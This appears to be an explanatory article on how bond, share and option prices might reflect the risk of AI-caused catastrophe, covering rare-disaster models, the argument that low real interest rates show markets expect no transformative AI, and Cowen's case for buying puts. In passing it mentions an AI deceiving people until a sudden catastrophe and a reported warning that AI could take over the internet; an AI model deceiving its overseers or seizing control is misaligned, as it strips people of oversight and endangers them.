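# Harmful AI as an investment risk: how markets price the possibility that capable systems destroy economic value

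## How the chance of an AI disaster enters an asset's price

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cost investors money by harming a company, a whole economy or everyone alive. It could also do no harm but earn too little to repay the people who financed it. Economists disagree about whether the prices of shares, bonds and insurance already reflect either risk, and about whether anyone who thinks they don't could profit from being right.

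Transformative AI is AI that greatly changes living standards or human survival, for better or worse. Nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a baseline of a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction over the next decade or so, which is about 0.1% a year over ten years. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. How much a 0.1% annual risk should affect an asset's price depends on how investors value assets.

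### From payments to a price

A share is a claim on a stream of future payments. Its price is the sum of the payments investors expect, each reduced for the wait at a yearly rate called the discount rate. Suppose a share will pay 4 next year, its payments will grow by 3% a year after that, and investors discount at 7%. Next year's payment is worth 4/1.07 = 3.74 today, and the 4.12 due a year later is worth 3.60. Each payment is worth a little less today than the one before it, and the endless series adds up to 4/(0.07 − 0.03) = 100.

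Now suppose the share has a 1% chance each year of becoming permanently worthless, a probability economists call a hazard rate. The payment due in ten years now has a 90% chance of arriving, and the payment due in fifty years a 61% chance. This is almost the same as raising the discount rate by one percentage point, so the share is worth about 4/(0.08 − 0.03) = 80. Exact arithmetic in yearly steps gives 78.7. A 1% yearly risk removes about a fifth of the price because much of the share's value comes from distant payments. Those more than 25 years away account for 39% of the original 100.

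The price depends a good deal on how long the danger lasts and how likely a disaster is each year. If the danger ends after ten years, the share is worth about 92. If the danger lasts forever but the chance of disaster is 0.1% a year, the price falls only to between 97 and 98.

The example also assumes that payments keep growing at 3% until the disaster comes, that the loss is total and, most importantly, that investors go on discounting at 7% whatever else the disaster would do to their lives. This last assumption is harmless if the danger is a lawsuit against one company, but badly wrong if it is a depression.

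### What a unit of money is worth in each future

Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the opening chapter of a finance textbook, derives one formula that covers every asset. An investor keeps buying an asset until the satisfaction he gives up by spending less today just equals the satisfaction he expects from its payoff later. At that point

**price = E[M × payoff]**

where E is the average over all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. M is the stochastic discount factor: the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state. "Stochastic" means only that M differs from one future to another. It is high in futures where people are poor, because an extra unit then meets a more pressing need.

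In the usual version, M equals a discount for impatience multiplied by (future consumption/present consumption)^−γ, where γ is the investor's risk aversion. Most finance economists put γ between 2 and 5. If γ is 3 and consumption halves, an extra unit of consumption counts for 2³ = 8 times as much as it does now.

A safe bond that pays 1 in every future therefore has the price E[M], so the more people fear being poor, the more they pay for the bond and the less interest it earns. An asset that pays badly when M is high must sell at a low price to attract buyers, and the extra return investors demand for holding it is the risk premium. The premium compensates investors for the timing of the losses, so a share whose price swings wildly, but with no connection to the rest of its owners' finances, carries no premium.

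### Four kinds of harm

A contained loss is harm limited to one firm or sector, such as a lawsuit or a failed product. A survivable disaster damages the whole economy, but people, courts and markets still function well enough for some assets to pay investors. Extinction leaves no investor alive to receive a payment. Displacement shifts income from workers and existing firms to the owners of AI, even if total output rises.

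A simplified calculation shows how they differ. Without growth or impatience, M is 1 in ordinary futures and a safe bond paying 1 next year costs 1. Now suppose each kind of harm has a 1% chance of happening.

| Harm | Company profits | Safe bond paying 1 | Value of money to survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained loss | Fall at the firm or sector concerned | Pays as before; price stays at 1.00 | Unchanged |
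| Survivable disaster (consumption halves, γ = 3) | Fall almost everywhere | Still pays if the government honours its debts; price rises to 1.07 | 8 times as high |
| Extinction | Nothing for anyone to collect | Worthless; price falls to 0.99 | No survivors, so M is zero |
| Displacement (household consumption falls by a quarter, γ = 4) | Rise at AI companies, lag behind the economy elsewhere | Still pays; price rises to 1.02 | About 3 times as high for the displaced |

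The 100-to-80 example describes a contained loss. Investors who own many companies are not meaningfully poorer, so M doesn't change and only the payoff shrinks. If the harm falls on outsiders and no court makes the company pay for it, the payoff doesn't shrink either.

In the survivable disaster, the bond's price is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 = 1.07. A share that pays 1 in ordinary times and 0.5 in the disaster has a price of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 × 0.5 = 1.03. Its average payoff is 0.995, so its expected return is −3.4%, compared with −6.5% on the bond. Both returns are negative because the example leaves out growth and impatience. The gap of about 3 points is the risk premium, and it comes from a 1% chance of an event that most investors would never see.

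Extinction reduces M, the weight on each payoff, to zero for every asset. The share and the bond both cost 0.99, so both must return one percentage point more if investors survive, and the gap between their returns stays the same. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) conclude that a change in the chance of extinction cannot alter the price of one asset relative to another that pays on the same date. They add that M might also reach zero in an economy so abundant that nobody wants for anything.

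Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, shows that a general loss of property rights has the same effect on prices as the end of the world, because a claim that no court will enforce is as useless as one with no owner. An AI catastrophe that wiped out the records of who owns what would therefore affect prices in the same way as extinction, even if most people survived.

The displacement figures come from *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which presents a model by a Federal Reserve economist. AI agents wrote up the paper to his specification. In the model, total consumption jumps by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, leaving that household with 25% less. The same event makes AI's owners richer, so the value of an extra dollar depends on who receives it. The table uses the household's valuation because the household sets the prices in Chen's model.

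Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract for a related model by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In that model, growth accelerates from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the premium on shares widens from 6% to over 20%. These figures are calibrations of an event that has never happened, so they show that rapid growth and low safe interest rates can coexist but reveal little about how likely that is.

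### Rare disasters in the historical record

Economists first proposed that the risk of rare disasters drives ordinary asset prices to explain why shares had returned so much more than safe debt. Between 1889 and 1978, American shares returned about 7% a year after inflation, while short-term government debt returned 0.8%. In 1985, Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that the standard model, given the usual variation in American consumption, could produce a premium of only about 0.35 percentage points, compared with the about 6 points that investors had received.

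Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a possible crash to Mehra and Prescott's model. In one version, output falls to half its normal level in a single year. With a crash probability of 0.3% a year and risk aversion of 5.3, the model gives a safe rate of 0.89% and an equity premium of 6.15 points, almost exactly the historical figures. If the crash removes only a quarter of output, matching those figures requires a probability of around 1% and risk aversion above 8. This sensitivity to crash size was a weakness, because Rietz had picked his crashes as examples. American industrial production per person did nearly halve in the Great Depression, but consumption, which M depends on, fell by only 22%.

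In *The Equity Risk Premium: A Solution?*, Mehra and Prescott (1988) argued against this explanation. If fear of disaster pushes safe rates down, they wrote, rates should have risen once the Cuban missile crisis had passed and nuclear war looked less likely, but rates did not rise.

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, found 60 occasions across 35 countries and 100 years on which output per person fell by 15% or more, a rate of 1.7% per country per year. The falls ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%, and ten were at least 45%.

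With these figures and risk aversion of 4, the expected return on government bills drops from 12.7% in a world without disasters to 3.5%, and the premium on shares rises from 0.16 to 3.6 points. Allowing for company debt raises the premium to 5.4 points, compared with about 7 in the data. With risk aversion of 3, the premium is only 1.6 points, or 2.4 with company debt, so much of the model's success in matching the data depends on the level of risk aversion, which nobody can observe directly.

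A disaster's severity affects the premium far more than its frequency. In Barro's model, a 7-point premium requires a yearly disaster probability of 1.0% if disasters always halve output, and 13.9% if they always cut it by a quarter. Moderate economic damage from AI would therefore have to be much more likely than catastrophic damage to move prices as much.

The 1.7% figure is less reliable than a count of 60 suggests. About 47 of the 60 falls belong to the two world wars and the Great Depression, so the evidence is closer to three global events and some local ones. None of the falls involved a new technology getting out of control.

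Supposedly safe assets can also lose value in a disaster. In the Great Depression, shares lost an average of 15.3% a year after inflation while government bills gained 7.5%, as the theory predicts. In the Second World War, shares lost 13.5% a year and bills lost 18.0%, mostly because inflation eroded the bills' value. Barro estimates that 25 of the 60 disasters brought partial default of this kind. Owners of government debt would gain in an AI disaster that resembled a depression, but might not in one that resembled a war.

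### Why the two worst outcomes pull interest rates apart

Barro answers the missile-crisis objection by arguing that nuclear war combines two dangers with opposite effects on interest rates. When people fear a disaster they expect to survive, they save more and move their savings into assets that will still pay out. Both responses lower the safe rate, and the shift from shares to bonds widens the equity premium. Fear of the end of the world instead gives people less reason to save. Bonds and shares would be equally worthless afterwards, so nobody has a reason to swap one for the other, and both must offer a higher return to attract money.

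In Barro's 2005 calibration, where a survivable disaster halves output, each extra percentage point of its yearly probability lowers the safe rate by about seven points, while each extra point of extinction risk raises it by one. If fear of AI added seven times as much to the probability of extinction as to that of a survivable disaster, the safe rate would therefore stay roughly the same.

Share prices behave more strangely. Adding a 1% chance of extinction cuts the ratio of share prices to earnings from 24.7 to 19.6, very close to the fall from 100 to 80 in the simple example. Adding a 1% chance of a survivable disaster to a world without any raises the ratio, from 14.0 to 24.7. The wish to save more outweighs the dislike of shares whenever risk aversion exceeds 1. The toy share above, at 1.03, rose for the same reason. (If the disaster threatens one country whose investors can buy foreign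 assets, its shares do fall.)

This is the least convincing part of the theory. American price-earnings ratios fell in the early years of both world wars, when fear of disaster was presumably growing. Barro can reconcile this with the low wartime interest rates only by assuming that the chance of general default rose between three and seven times as much as the chance of a survivable disaster. He acknowledges that he had no separate measure of either.

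### Selling short and buying puts

One common way to bet on falling prices is a short sale, in which a trader borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. A share sold at 100 and bought back at 80 leaves a profit of 20, minus the cost of borrowing. If the price rises instead, the potential loss has no upper limit.

A put option is a contract that pays its holder if an asset's price falls below a set level before a set date. A put set at 80 pays 30 if the price drops to 50. If the price stays above 80, the buyer loses only what the option cost.

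Under the pricing formula, a payoff in a survivable disaster is worth many times its face amount if the other party can still pay, while a payoff at extinction is worth nothing.

### Harm and disappointment

An AI product can work as promised, injure nobody, and still be a poor investment because rivals copy it or customers refuse to pay much for it. In the pricing formula, this failure lowers the payoff but hardly changes M, since customers who got a good product cheaply are, if anything, better off. It would become a survivable disaster only if many AI investments failed together and caused banks to fail or employment to fall.

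A chance of total loss and slower growth in payments can lower a share's price by the same amount. If the share worth 100 faced no hazard but its payments grew by 2% a year instead of 3%, it would be worth 4/(0.07 − 0.02) = 80, the same as under a 1% yearly chance of total loss. Andrews and Farboodi point out more generally that a move in share prices may come from M or from expected profits. They study government bonds instead, whose promised payments do not depend on whether AI companies make money.

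## The view that low interest rates show markets expect no AI disaster

Government bond prices may reflect what investors expect AI to do to the economy as a whole. In January 2023, the economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years, whether it made everyone rich or killed everyone.

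According to this argument, someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has little reason to save today, and someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to. If enough people expect either outcome, saving falls, and borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation).

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), a longer version from that November, defined "aligned" transformative AI as raising world economic growth above 30% a year and "unaligned" AI as causing human extinction. Halperin defended the same claim, from the 2026 version of the paper, in the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

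### From a bond's price to an interest rate

A safe bond that pays 1 next year costs E[M]. If the chance of extinction during the year is λ, then M is zero with that probability and takes its usual form otherwise, so

**bond price = e^−ρ × (1 − λ) × E[(future consumption/present consumption)^−γ]**

Suppose that growth (strictly, the logarithm of the consumption ratio) follows a bell curve with average g and standard deviation σ. The last term then equals e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²), a standard result for bell curves. A bond that earns the interest rate r costs e^−r, and 1 − λ is very nearly e^−λ when λ is small. Matching the exponents gives

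**r ≈ ρ + λ + γg − ½γ²σ²**

- ρ is impatience, the yearly rate at which people mark down the future even if they are sure to live to see it.
- λ is the hazard rate of extinction.
- γ is aversion to unequal consumption. It measures how much people dislike being poor in one year and rich in another, or poor in one possible future and rich in another, which is why the same number also serves as risk aversion.
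- g is the expected growth of consumption.
- σ is uncertainty about that growth. It lowers the rate because a bad surprise hurts more than an equally large good surprise helps, so people save more as a precaution.

With ρ at 1%, λ at zero, γ at 1 and g at 2%, the real interest rate is about 3%. If σ is 2%, the last term lowers the rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Raising λ to 1% lifts the rate to 4%. If λ stays at zero, growth of 10% would lift the rate to 11%, and growth of 30% would lift it to 31%.

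Bond yields reveal an expected boom much more clearly than an expected extinction. Jones's baseline risk of about 0.1% a year would raise the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points. In November 2026, the yield on ordinary 30-year US government bonds fell by almost twice that much in six trading days, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Nobody could detect a risk that small among movements like these.

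The formula also shows why Chow and his co-authors look at bonds instead of shares. A share's price is next year's payment divided by r − g, and if payments grow as fast as consumption, r − g equals ρ + (γ − 1)g when the risks are negligible. If γ is above 1, faster growth raises the discount rate more than it raises the growth of payments, so the share's price falls. Extinction would also make the share worthless. Share prices are therefore hard to interpret, whereas both outcomes they consider should raise the real interest rate.

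### What forecasts of AI would imply for rates

To estimate how large the effect should be, Chow and colleagues put published forecasts into a version of this formula that allows for uncertainty about when AI arrives. For their baseline, they took the yearly chance of transformative AI from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra: 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They assumed a 15% chance that the AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30% a year. Before its arrival, they assumed growth of 1.8% a year.

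The model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with the baseline forecasts. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (baseline) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

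In their data, real interest rates had never gone above 5%, so they concluded that investors considered transformative AI within ten years very unlikely.

Raising the chance that the AI is lethal from 0% to 100% increases the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because the payment from a 30-year bond bought today would be nearly worthless to the buyer in either case. A dead buyer couldn't use the payment, and a living one would be too rich for it to matter much. After twenty years of 30% growth, people would consume about 190 times as much as before, and with γ at 1, an extra unit of consumption would matter to them 190 times less.

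This makes the argument look like stronger evidence against extinction risk than it is. In the baseline, transformative AI has a little over a 60% chance of arriving within thirty years, and 15% of arrivals end in extinction, which puts the extinction risk at just under 10%. If the other 85% of arrivals left growth at 1.8% instead of raising it to 30%, the extinction risk alone would add only about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year rate. Almost all of the predicted three-point rise depends on the growth boom, so an investor who took the danger seriously but doubted the boom would have little reason to demand a higher rate.

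### Growth and interest rates across countries

Real interest rates seem to be higher when faster growth lies ahead. The forum post compared yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, with growth over the following 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher yields generally came before faster growth. But the oldest of these series starts in 1985, so it contains very few separate 20-year periods, and the four economies tend to grow and slow together.

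In their 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues ran a better test, asking whether real interest rates rose when forecasters became more optimistic about growth. They took ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation from a survey of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. For real rates, they used the yields on inflation-linked bonds where a country had them, and elsewhere subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. Where they had the data, they also subtracted an allowance for default risk. They compared each survey with the next one and with the surveys two and five years later.

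The relationship was positive in every version. A rise of one percentage point in expected growth went with a rise in real rates of 0.2 to 1 point, averaging 0.53. That is about half the effect in the worked example, where γ is 1. If γ is about 0.5, growth of 10% implies a real rate of 6% instead of 11%. A change of that size would still be hard for investors to miss, so the smaller estimate weakens the argument but does not refute it.

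A larger difficulty is that changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in the changes in rates. The main results also exclude any survey in which a country's expected growth had moved by more than half a percentage point since the previous one. This was done to reduce noise, and the effect has the same direction when those surveys are included. Still, a pattern that comes mostly from small revisions may not hold for a jump from 2% growth to 30%. The correlations also don't prove that growth expectations cause the change in rates. A test using news about patents was planned, but the 2023 version contains no results from it.

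The evidence that danger reduces saving comes almost entirely from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on schooling. When researchers there corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, those people invested more in crops and livestock. Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

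These people faced their own deaths in a world that would carry on without them. There is much less evidence on shared dangers, and the forum post and the paper give conflicting accounts of the Cold War studies. The forum post says that people who feared nuclear war saved less. The paper reports that Americans who feared it saved more, and that fear was associated with lower saving only in a comparison of 19 rich countries. This evidence can't support either side until someone establishes which account is right.

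### Two readings of a low rate

Chow and colleagues write that low long-term rates mean either that transformative AI is a long way off or that investors are badly wrong. They prefer the first explanation because of the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market reliably. Under this hypothesis, prices can still be wrong, but nobody can tell in advance whether they are too high or too low.

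Supporters of the efficient market hypothesis cite two cases in which share prices seem to have reflected information before it was public. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, traders seem to have identified the responsible supplier before investigators had published any firm findings. After the first announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the shares of lithium producers rose by 461%, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. In both cases the answer already existed and somebody probably knew it, whereas nobody has that kind of knowledge about when transformative AI will arrive. Critics of the hypothesis often cite the 2020 pandemic, which many investors were slow to take seriously.

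The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that any test of whether a price is right also tests the formula used to calculate the right price. Chow and his co-authors acknowledge this. A third possible reading of low rates is therefore that investors do expect AI to change the world, but the formula is wrong about how that expectation affects their saving.

If investors are wrong and the formula is right, a trader could profit in two ways. The first is to short long-term government bonds. For each percentage point that interest rates rise, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its "duration", the average number of years until its payments arrive. By this rule, a three-point rise would cut the value of a fund with a duration of 20 years by 60%. The rule overstates the losses from large rises, and an exact calculation for a single payment due in 20 years gives about 45%.

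By one estimate, $1 trillion is at stake in the American bond market. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasury bonds with an average duration of four years, so a three-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cost them about $2 trillion. Bonds maturing in more than ten years accounted for just over half of that loss.

The second way is to borrow now and spend the money, for instance on AI safety research. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5 on average. He would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100%.

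### Would people who expected the end behave like this?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that traders will not act on such beliefs. A trader who sells bonds short makes money only if other investors come to share his fear while there is still time to enjoy the profit. Competition among investors also does little to get such beliefs into prices. Good analysts of ordinary companies end up managing more money because their forecasts are tested repeatedly, but a forecast of extinction can't build up a record of success.

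Chow and his co-authors reply that this argument requires believing both that AI will go from harmless to lethal almost overnight and that investors will notice nothing beforehand. They add that borrowing to spend makes sense even if interest rates never move.

The second answer is sound advice for someone who believes in the danger, but it doesn't show that market rates would reflect that belief. Asset prices depend roughly on the average view of investors, weighted by wealth, and the paper makes this point in another context. A few thousand worried people running down their savings would make no visible difference to a market of $17 trillion. Low rates are good evidence that the owners of most wealth are not acting as if extinction were near, but weaker evidence that they have studied the question and found the danger small.

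Other critics doubt that people who think extinction is likely would spend their savings. A losing card player plays as if the next cards will be good, because he can win only if they are. Similarly, these people might plan for the futures in which they survive, where they will need their savings.

The comparison is poor because a lost game is worth nothing however well it was played, while a holiday taken the year before extinction is still worth having. The formula already counts the futures in which people survive, through the term 1 − λ, and it still implies less saving. The objection is more plausible as a description of how people behave. Households save out of habit and for their children, and few change their pension saving after reading a forecast. Chow and colleagues reply that short-sighted households don't matter as long as financial markets are forward-looking, but that depends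 on traders, which returns the argument to Yudkowsky's point.

### Disasters that lower rates, and booms that don't raise them

Survivable disasters are a more serious problem for the argument because the risk of them lowers interest rates. In Barro's calibration, this effect is about seven times as strong as the upward effect of extinction risk. An investor who feared that AI would cause a depression would want to own the bonds that the short sellers are selling, so interest rates can be low even when investors are quite worried about AI.

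Chow and colleagues accept this and answer that they are writing about extinction. That is a fair limit on scope, but it means their argument can't show that investors expect no AI disaster of any kind.

The uncertainty term in the formula has a similar effect even without a catastrophe. If γ is 3, three extra points of expected growth raise the rate by nine points, but an increase in σ from almost nothing to 15% lowers it by ten. News that made people expect faster growth but feel much less sure of their own future could therefore lower rates slightly.

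There are also reasons why a boom might not discourage saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The 2023 paper discusses a version of this problem, from the economist Philip Trammell. An extra dollar would soon matter less if growth mostly brought more of the goods people already have, but it could stay valuable if growth brought new ones. Someone who expects to be able to buy ten more years of healthy life in 2045, for example, has a strong reason to save for it. Growth that lifts everyone equally would also leave people as keen to save as before if they cared only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. In both cases the prospect of extinction would still raise rates, but the prospect of a boom, which accounts for nearly all of the predicted rise, would not.

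The gains from AI might also go to only a few people. Chow and his co-authors answer that those few would own most of the wealth, so their reluctance to save would largely determine interest rates, and that everyone else would almost certainly gain something from growth of 30% a year. Maresca's model, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reproduced, gives the opposite result, with yields falling slightly at every maturity even if businesses adopt AI very quickly. Which result is right depends on whether the people who set bond prices expect to be among the winners, and nobody has good data on that.

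### Why long-term rates have risen to about 3%

Real rates have risen since the argument first appeared. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked American bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Halperin put it at 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026) put it at 3.02% on 20 August, and a second edition put it at about 2.95% on 24 September. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

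The formula happens to give 3% in the worked example with no transformative AI. This doesn't settle much, because the paper's model overstated the 2022 rate by more than a point, and the paper treats the model's predictions about changes as more reliable. The rate has changed by about 1.4 points since then. If AI were the only cause, that change would fit a 20% to 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, based on the results in the table. A 1.4-point change is still far below the 6.5 points that correspond to an even chance within ten years.

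Halperin took a similar position in the Mercatus Center interview. He thought rates ruled out any confident expectation of 30% growth, or even 10%, in the near future. He also said that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in rates, although 5% would be astounding by American standards.

Anyone who sold long-term inflation-linked bonds short at the end of 2022 has gained from the rise in yields. A fund with a duration of 20 years would have lost about a quarter of its value from that rise, before counting interest and the cost of the trade. But the short sale would have made the same gain whatever caused yields to rise, and there are several possible causes other than AI.

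One is government borrowing, because a government that runs larger deficits has to attract more savings, which should push rates up. To test this, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in _Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?_, studied the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded. The four estimates they used, all drawn from bond prices, rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

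The two economists then listed 52 pieces of news about the federal budget, including votes in Congress, official cost estimates and election results, and added up the changes in the natural rate over the three days around each. The changes totaled 0.23 points, about a fifth of the rise, and the average daily change on those days was too small to distinguish from chance. They deliberately made the list long, so even a fifth is probably too high. Over the same period, the official projection of federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of national income.

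News about AI did not explain the rise in the natural rate either, since the rate fell slightly around the release of major models. It also fell around meetings of the US Federal Reserve. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and suggest looking for global causes, such as foreign governments buying fewer Western assets, the after-effects of post-pandemic inflation, or spending on low-carbon energy.

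Their method works best for news that arrives suddenly. It could easily miss the effect of AI investment, which investors learn about gradually from company accounts and bond sales. Halperin thinks borrowing to build data centres is probably raising rates already, and he mentioned one Meta bond issue of around $27 billion. Such borrowing can push rates up even if no lender believes in transformative AI, because the companies are competing for savings today. But he attributes most of the rise in rates since the pandemic to the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation.

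Federal Reserve officials disagree even about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Governor Michael Barr has modestly raised his estimate of the natural interest rate because of higher productivity. Chair Kevin Warsh argues that AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

Christensen and Rudebusch's data also stop before the latest rise in ten-year bond yields, from late February to late September 2026. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of this rise was in the real rate and little was due to higher expected inflation.

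## The view that those who fear disaster should bet against the market, and the limits of such bets

Short-selling long-term bonds makes money if other investors come to expect an economic boom or human extinction. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe should make a simpler bet, against the stock market. If they won't, he says, they probably don't believe their own warnings as firmly as they think.

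### Cowen's challenge

Cowen has asked many worried people whether they have considered betting against the market. He listed ten answers that he thinks fail on first inspection, but explained what was wrong with only one of them, the complaint about gambling.

| Reply | Answer that fits Cowen's argument |
|---|---|
| Why should I have to gamble? | Anyone who expects a disaster already stands to lose from it, so the bet reduces his risk. |
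| My friends and I made money on Nvidia, so we were right. | That was a bet that AI would be important, not that it would be dangerous. |
| I don't know how to short, and amateurs shouldn't. | Buying a put is easy, and the buyer can lose only what it cost. |
| Did the stock market predict Hitler? | If investors overlook disasters, protection against them is cheap. |
| The end may be sudden, and the AI would deceive us until then. | Many disasters would have milder early stages. |
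| I don't know when it will happen. | Options have various expiry dates, and buyers can renew them. |
| I can earn more by owning Nvidia. | He can own Nvidia and a put. |
| I'm not buying shares. | That avoids a loss but earns nothing from a crash. |
| If the world is ending, why would I need money? | Money would matter a great deal in a disaster that people survive. |
| If the world doesn't end, things will be great. | Then he can easily afford the lost premiums. |

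The British science journalist Tom Chivers thought AI would most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea. He also saw a smaller but real chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless. In August 2026, Cowen replied in *Mistakes in financial economics* that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that are far "out of the money", which pay nothing at expiry unless prices have fallen a long way.

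Such puts are cheap, and the buyer doesn't need to borrow. If AI makes the economy boom, the gains on his shares should easily cover the premiums. Cowen expects most of the bad scenarios to include a period of great worry and damage before everyone dies, and the puts would pay well during that period. The buyer can also sell the puts before the crash has run its course, because their price rises once other investors take fright.

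Some people answer that markets are bad at pricing such long-term risks. Cowen replies that this is all the more reason to buy puts, since they would be too cheap. He also doesn't accept owning AI shares as a sign of conviction, because someone can buy shares for completely mistaken reasons and still earn a normal return, whereas a bet against the market usually loses money unless the fear behind it was justified.

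Cowen is right that investors can own both shares and protection, which answers the first half of Chivers's objection, but a put can be cheap and still be a bad buy.

### A put that costs 1 and pays 20

Suppose a fund of shares trades at 100, and a one-year put with a strike price of 60 costs 1. If the fund crashes to 40, the put pays 20. The buyer breaks even on average if the yearly chance of such a crash is 5%, counting only crashes in which the buyer is alive to collect and someone can pay.

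Now suppose an AI disaster has a 2% chance each year, and that the buyer could collect in half of such disasters. The chance of a payout is then 1% a year, and the buyer loses an average of 80 cents of each dollar spent on puts.

A 2% yearly chance is high by most people's standards. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance over a decade is about 1.05% a year. Someone who held that estimate and expected no other cause of a crash would lose an average of 79 cents per dollar bet, even if every extinction came with a crash long enough to collect on. To break even, they would need to believe that the yearly chance of a crash they could collect on was 5%, or about 40% over ten years.

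The put also pays in crashes that have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Technology shares on America's Nasdaq exchange fell by about 60% in the year after March 2000, when the dot-com boom ended. If the chance of another bust that size were 4% a year, the 1% chance of an AI disaster in which the buyer could still collect would bring the total to 5%, and the buyer would break even. But the seller also knows that such busts happen and will have included that risk in the put's price.

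The put can be worth buying even though it loses money on average, as home insurance does for almost everyone who buys it. It has a 1% chance of paying 20, so it is worth its price of 1 if money would be at least five times as valuable to the buyer in the disaster as it is now. For a buyer with a risk aversion of 3 whose consumption would halve in the disaster, money would be eight times as valuable, so the put would be worth 1.6.

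That argument supports only a modest purchase, because each put leaves its owner less poor in the disaster, which makes the next put less valuable. For example, a household that normally spends $60,000 a year and would have to live on half of that for one year should buy puts until the payout would raise its spending to about 58% of normal, where an extra dollar is worth five times as much as usual. It would need a payout of about $5,100, and the puts would cost about $255. If the slump lasted ten years, the household would need roughly ten times as much cover, at about $2,550 a year. Cowen's $5,000 or $10,000 would suit a richer household, or one that expected a worse slump.

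Sellers of puts also fear being poor after a disaster, so they charge more for puts that pay out in one. If every investor expected a 1% chance that a put would pay out in a disaster that halved consumption, it would sell for about 1.6, and nobody would gain by buying it. Puts are worth buying as insurance for people who think disaster more likely than other investors do, or who would suffer more from it. For example, an employee of an AI company who is paid partly in its shares could lose both his job and his savings in a crash.

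A worried person who buys no puts isn't necessarily insincere. He may have calculated that puts wouldn't help in the kind of disaster he fears, or that the risk is serious but doesn't justify spending 5% a year on them. Cowen's inference is much stronger against someone who says that large, visible, survivable AI disasters are likely in the next few years. That person should want puts, and if he owns none, he should be able to explain why.

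### Disasters in which nobody gets paid

A put option on the market is worthless after extinction, even if its owner predicted the disaster correctly. If people survive, the owner can benefit only if the seller is solvent, the market still works and money still buys things.

For options traded on an American exchange, a clearing house pays the buyer even if the seller fails. This arrangement has survived some hard tests, including the collapse in October 1997 of a fund run by Victor Niederhoffer, the speculator Cowen cites for the view that investors should never be net short of anything. The fund collapsed because it had sold puts on American shares, but the buyers still got their money.

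Clearing houses hold reserves only against losses that somebody thought plausible. During the crash of October 1987, Hong Kong's stock exchange closed for four days, and the company that guaranteed the city's futures contracts couldn't cover the losses without a government-backed rescue. Private contracts can be even weaker. The insurer AIG had sold protection on huge amounts of mortgage debt, and it would have failed in September 2008 if the US government had not stepped in.

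An exchange may also stay shut for much longer than four days, as New York's did for over four months in 1914. The put keeps its value on paper during a closure, but its owner can't sell it when he most needs the money, and it may expire after prices have recovered.

Inflation is a less obvious danger, because a put's strike price is a fixed sum of money. In the German hyperinflation of 1922 and 1923, savers lost nearly everything, but share prices rose enormously in marks, so a put on German shares would have expired worthless.

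An AI disaster might damage the financial system more directly than any of these did. Franzen also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Such an event would frighten investors enough to make puts very valuable, but it could also cut off the brokers, banks and exchanges a buyer needs to collect the payout.

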